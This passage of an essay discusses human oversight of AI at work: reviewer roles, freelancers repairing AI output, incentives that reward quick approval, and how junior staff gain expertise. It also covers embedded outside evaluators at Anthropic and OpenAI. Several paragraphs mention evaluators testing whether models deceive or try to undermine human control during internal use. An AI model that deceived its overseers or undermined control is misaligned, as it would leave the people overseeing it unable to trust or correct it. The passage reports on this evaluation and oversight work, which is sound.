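| Domain expert | What counts as a failure | Traces and users' reactions | Sets the standard | Their own habits, which nobody else checks |
| Evaluation engineer | Whether a new version is better than the old one | Labelled outputs and grader scores | Usually advises on launch | Failures that no test covers |
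| Operations staff | Whether to escalate a problem or stop the system | Alerts and complaints | Can restrict or stop the system, if managers allow it | Failures that trigger no alert |
| Compliance or AI governance officer | Whether to allow a use, and on what terms | Risk assessments and records | Can refuse or set conditions | How staff really use the tool |
| Internal auditor | Whether others carried out the checks they promised | Logs, samples and interviews | Reports to the board | Checks that people carry out but that catch nothing |
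| Outside evaluator | Whether the company's claims are true | Whatever the company gives access to | Publishes within agreed limits | Whatever the company doesn't show |

In their framework *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide human oversight of AI into real-time, systemic and compliance oversight. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to look for bleeding in brain scans. A radiologist who corrects the report for one patient does real-time oversight. A developer who notices that the system has become less accurate over many scans and retrains it does systemic oversight. A compliance officer who reads patients' reports and orders the hospital's supplier to fix the system because it no longer meets its legal or contractual obligations does compliance oversight.

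The first two roles in the table mainly do real-time oversight, while domain experts and evaluation engineers mostly do systemic oversight. Operations staff connect the two by passing on problems that no single reviewer can fix. If the radiologist corrects the same error thirty times and tells nobody, those thirty patients benefit, but the error still gets through whenever a colleague misses it.

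Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to four uses of AI, including hiring. When they listed who was responsible for what in the hiring example, they found a risk that each of two designated overseers would leave a problem to the other. An employer can avoid this by making one person responsible for each decision and naming a deputy.

A job description should also state what the reviewer is meant to achieve. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three goals: taking over when a system fails, detecting its errors, and working with it to do better than either could alone. Each is harder than the one before. The dermatologists described earlier did not reach the third goal, because they would have scored higher by accepting all of their tool's answers. A hospital that only needs someone to take over when the system fails can hire for that, but it shouldn't expect higher accuracy as well.

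Several of these roles are easier to find in accounts of particular organisations than in employment statistics. AnkiHub's medical students served as domain experts, and OpenAI's incident response teams do the work of operations staff. The demand for Husain and Shankar's course suggests that employers want evaluation skills, though many who took it may have kept their old job titles. The senior engineers under Amazon's disputed sign-off rule also already had other work.

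The Jamaica Gleaner's *AI is creating jobs as well as erasing them* (2026) argues that public services that produce large numbers of AI-written letters and analyses will need staff whose main job is to check them. Official British guidance already tells civil servants to verify such output independently. The article cites the Dutch benefits scandal as a warning. Tax authorities there used algorithms to flag families for fraud investigations and wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents. That system did not write letters, but the case illustrates what can happen when no one with enough authority questions an algorithm's results.

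### Freelancers who repair AI output

Some people are now paid to fix mistakes made by a client's AI tool. The Guardian published figures on this work in September 2026, and Search Engine Journal's *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* summarises them. The marketplace Freelancer.com counted 10,760 listings for correcting AI-generated work from August 2025 to June 2026, an increase of 87%. Graphic design was the most common category, followed by video editing, proofreading and content writing. Upwork, another marketplace, reported a 70% yearly rise in jobs fixing AI output. Searches for "AI cleanup" services on a third marketplace, Fiverr, grew more than twentyfold between 2023 and 2026.

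The count is a poor measure of total employment. If each listing led to ten hours of work, all 10,760 would add up to about 60 full-time jobs worldwide for a year, or about 600 at a hundred hours each. Some listings probably never led to any work, because the client offered too little or gave up.

Freelancer.com also found the listings by searching for phrases such as "correct AI" and "AI error". This method misses clients who want an AI-generated logo cleaned up but don't mention that AI made it, and it may include clients who want a programmer to fix an AI product. It also leaves out employees who repair AI output as part of their normal jobs, and they may well outnumber the freelancers.

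Other freelance work has declined. A study in *Management Science*, cited by Search Engine Journal, found that posts for the writing and coding jobs most exposed to automation fell by 21% relative to less exposed jobs within eight months of ChatGPT's launch. *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports a count of more than 2.2 million Upwork projects from 2025, in which posts for writing jobs fell by 32% and those for translation by 20%. Repair work can grow fast without making up for such losses, leaving freelancers as a group with less work.

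Freelancers' accounts suggest that clients underestimate how long repairs take. Todd Van Linda, an illustrator in Florida, told the Guardian about a client who offered around $500 to fix 13 to 15 AI-generated pictures for a children's book and expected each to take 15 minutes. At that speed, the job would have paid at least $133 an hour, twice Van Linda's usual rate of $65. Van Linda turned it down. Another freelancer, Nathan McConnell, spent two to three hours on each card of an AI-generated tarot deck whose figures had extra fingers and two left feet. At two hours per picture, the children's book would have paid less than $20 an hour. A client and a freelancer could settle such a disagreement by first timing one paid sample repair.

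It isn't clear who hires freelancers to fix AI's work. Al-Sibai's *Desperate Companies Now Hiring Humans to Fix What AI Botched* describes companies that dismissed staff, turned to AI and then paid freelancers to fix the results. Matt Barrie, who runs Freelancer.com, says many clients are entrepreneurs and small firms that tried AI first and got stuck. The repair work Al-Sibai describes replaces part of a job that somebody lost, but some of Barrie's clients might never have hired anyone without AI, in which case the repair is additional work for freelancers.

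The freelancers disagree about how long the work will last. Kym Dunbar, a writer and editor, expects much of the work of making AI text sound human to disappear within five to ten years. A graphic designer in Spain thinks AI will match her in logo and packaging design within a year or two. Van Linda stopped taking repair jobs in late 2025 and says that clients disappointed by AI have since come to him for hand-drawn pictures.

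Some experts are paid to train models so the output needs less correction. Mercor, a startup that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). The average is about $133 per contractor per day, which doesn't account for how many hours they work. These contractors teach models rather than check output in an office, but if the teaching succeeds, offices will need fewer people for the kinds of checking it covers.

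### Evaluators inside the AI laboratories

Engineers at AI laboratories increasingly direct and check a model's work. One example is the Anthropic engineer who decided whether to deploy Claude's repair. But these engineers usually want their own projects to succeed, and their employers have commercial reasons to release new models. The laboratories have therefore begun to let outsiders examine their work from within.

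Outside evaluators used to depend mostly on documents and short tests. In May 2026, METR published a review of the part of an Anthropic risk report that deals with models automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists some of the evidence: a draft of an internal review, five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in line with the changes discussed in the updated review. An outside reader can thus improve a company's argument, but one who relies on documents may not know which other documents to ask for.

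Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that evaluators who test only the final version of a model test it too late, because a company may use a model internally long before releasing it. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use, and nobody can check those by questioning the model. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do such work, but the argument about timing holds regardless.

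In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. The evaluators are supposed to see that information and publish their conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports, however, that the company can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

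OpenAI announced a narrower programme in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a six-person Apollo team will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine human control during training, testing and internal use. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

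*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, staff from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine how well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception. They will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and will be able to read the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and will decide on any request for further access. It will pay for computing power but won't pay Transluce or its staff.

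Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI sees it in advance and may ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though some of the most serious risks in Apollo's argument arise during internal use. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, including those results. Transluce will disclose which of its requests OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

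Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts this with the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and considers its four assessors credible, but agrees that it falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but have not settled the details.

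### Whether the checkers are independent

An evaluator who works inside a company learns more about it but may also grow closer to it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can take away any power METR has there. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts people from AI laboratories. Gyges believes that an accountant with ties this close would have to withdraw from an audit.

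Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. The comparison is weak because a bank supervisor works for a regulator with legal powers, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation. An invited evaluator can warn the public about a dangerous release but can't stop it.

Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced its terms, and the lack of a veto addresses part of the criticism. If METR publishes a damaging report, Anthropic can end the arrangement, but everyone will know when it did so and what the report contained. The arrangement offers less protection against an evaluator who softens a finding to keep access or avoid upsetting a friend. A company can reduce that risk by using several evaluators with different ties and agreeing to a fixed term that it can't cut short. Anthropic also names SecureBio and Accenture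 as evaluators, and says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they examine.

Employees have less independence than METR. A compliance officer who delays a product may depend on the product's manager for a good performance review, and normally can't publish a dissent. Internal auditors are more independent if they report to the board and didn't design the checks they audit. In a small firm that can't separate these jobs, the person who reviews the leasing assistant should at least not get a bonus for launching it on time.

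### How employers reward checking

*The Verification Shift* (Deloitte-HKU Lab for Organizational Transformation, 2026) argues that reviewers will approve output without reading it properly if their employer mainly rewards speed, and will pay less attention if they suffer no consequences for errors. Gaube and colleagues likewise list productivity targets that reward quick acceptance among the obstacles to oversight.

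Counting the errors a reviewer finds doesn't solve this. Suppose 10% of drafts contain an error. Ana reads 30 drafts a day carefully and catches 70% of the errors, while Ben skims 60 and catches a third. Both find about two errors a day, but Ben misses about four and Ana misses about one.

| | Drafts reviewed | Errors found | Errors missed | Share of approved drafts with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
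| Ana | 30 | 2.1 | 0.9 | About 3% |
| Ben | 60 | 2 | 4 | About 7% |

Ben reviews twice as many drafts and finds almost as many errors, so he looks better on the first two measures. The difference shows only in the errors they miss, and the employer rarely knows about those unless it plants errors or has an expert recheck a sample. This calculation assumes reviewers correct the drafts in which they find errors.

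*The Verification Shift* recommends holding reviewers accountable when missed errors later cause rework, complaints or failed audits. That would give Ben a reason to slow down, but it can also punish people for a workload they didn't choose. If Ana's manager doubles her quota, she may have to skim too. An employer that holds her responsible for missed errors should therefore either let her set the pace or accept a longer queue. The paper gives no data on whether such accountability improves checking.

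Promotion creates a similar problem, because an analyst who produces ten reports can show them to a promotion committee, while a colleague who prevented three bad reports has little to show. Managers could correct this by recording the important errors that reviewers catch and asking the people who rely on a reviewer's work to comment on it. Finding out whether companies now promote careful reviewers less often than productive writers would require personnel records, because a survey of opinions can't replace them.

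### Skilled work or a worse job

The writer Cory Doctorow calls a person who gets help from a machine a "centaur", and a person who has to help a machine a "reverse centaur". Many disputes about checking jobs are over whether the reviewer is a centaur or a reverse centaur.

Tate and Yang, in *Like drinking from a firehose*, report that managers at an industry panel for business students in New Zealand said someone with little knowledge of a subject can now produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, which an expert then spends hours correcting and rewriting. By the managers' account, the reviewer's share of the work has risen from about 20% to more than 80%.

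These percentages imply that a report can take much less time overall but more of the reviewer's time. Suppose a report used to take 50 hours, including 10 of the reviewer's. If it now takes 20 hours and the reviewer does 80% of the work, the reviewer spends 16 hours, six more than before, although the company saves 30 overall. The reviewer saves time only if the total falls below 12.5 hours, a quarter of what it was. If colleagues also produce more reports because drafting has become so easy, the reviewer's load grows further.

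Tate and Yang describe burnout, low job satisfaction and high turnover among such experts. One manager at a large multinational aimed to cut its engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months. Some reviewers dealt with the volume by letting output through. These accounts come from a small group of organisations, and overloaded reviewers are probably more likely than contented ones to describe their experience.

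Employers also seem to value the expertise. *AI is creating jobs as well as erasing them* reports that some AI companies hire experienced professionals in many fields to judge and improve their agents' work. Huxiu cites Upwork figures showing 72% more work in services where freelancers use AI to enhance what they offer. One senior marketing consultant used AI to double their number of clients and raised their hourly rate by 20%. The consultant chose the clients and was responsible for the result, much as a centaur would be.

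The wider market is less encouraging for experts. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers over about 2.26 million contracts from 2021 to early 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), demand fell by about 7% in the job categories most exposed to language models. Education, work history and client ratings together became about 7.8% less useful there for predicting who would get hired, while the freelancer's price became more useful. The UCLA Anderson Review reports the researchers' conclusion that better-qualified workers may lose part of their advantage.

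This could be bad for checking, because a client who can't tell a careful editor from a careless one may choose the cheaper one and notice the difference only when an error gets through. But the decline is modest, and the study covers all kinds of freelance work in those categories. Buyers of repair work have also had one bad result already, so they may look more closely at skill than buyers of a first draft do.

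Whether the job is degrading probably depends more on the reviewer's power to refuse bad work than on the task. McConnell also spends hours correcting a machine's mistakes, but has told a client that some work was too poor to fix. An employee who must approve every report by five o'clock can't do that. An employer could give its experts the same freedom by letting them return a bad draft to the colleague who created it, who would have to make time to redo it. Colleagues would then have a reason to check their drafts before sending them.

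### Where the next experts will come from

Catalini and colleagues warned that automation removes the routine work through which junior staff develop judgment. *The Verification Shift* warns against assigning verification to junior staff. If models write the drafts and only senior staff may check them, junior staff have no obvious way to gain the experience they need to become senior.

Tate and Yang describe a possible cycle. Overloaded experts resign, and their employers replace them with less experienced people who trust the model more and approve its output faster. Quality then declines while the company sees shorter review times. Tate and Yang don't report measurements of this cycle, but each step is plausible given the evidence that less experienced people miss more errors.

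Huxiu reports that entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with a fall of 19.1% across the whole market. Clients asked for expert-level experience in nearly half of the IT projects in new AI fields. Companies don't usually train their future managers on Upwork, so these figures don't show what is happening to trainees in law firms or hospitals. Clients may also have stopped posting simple jobs because they now do them with AI, rather than because they prefer experts.

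People who already have the skill can lose it. Gaube and colleagues cite a study at several hospitals that raised concerns about endoscopists losing skill after they began using AI in colonoscopies. Observational studies like this one can't fully rule out other explanations, such as a change in patients. Even so, an employer who is hiring can't assume that an expert who has done all their work with a model for five years is still a good judge of its output.

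Trainees may learn to check better by reviewing a model's drafts than by writing their own. A trainee who writes one contract summary a day sees about 20 contracts a month, while one who checks a model's summaries against the originals might see 100, with a wider range of mistakes. This would work only if the trainee reads the contracts and somebody points out the errors they miss. A senior lawyer could recheck a random tenth of the summaries the trainee has reviewed, and the trainee could find out the same day whether they caught errors planted in others. Researchers could test whether checking teaches the skill better by training one group mainly on drafting and another mainly on checking, then comparing how many errors each finds in the same unfamiliar documents.

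A firm can also keep some manual work purely for practice. Suppose a trainee takes eight hours to write a report by hand and two hours to produce and check one with a model. If the trainee writes one report in five by hand, five reports take 16 hours, compared with 10 if the model drafts all of them and 40 if it drafts none. The firm still saves four fifths of the time it could have saved, and the trainee regularly has to work out an answer before seeing the model's.
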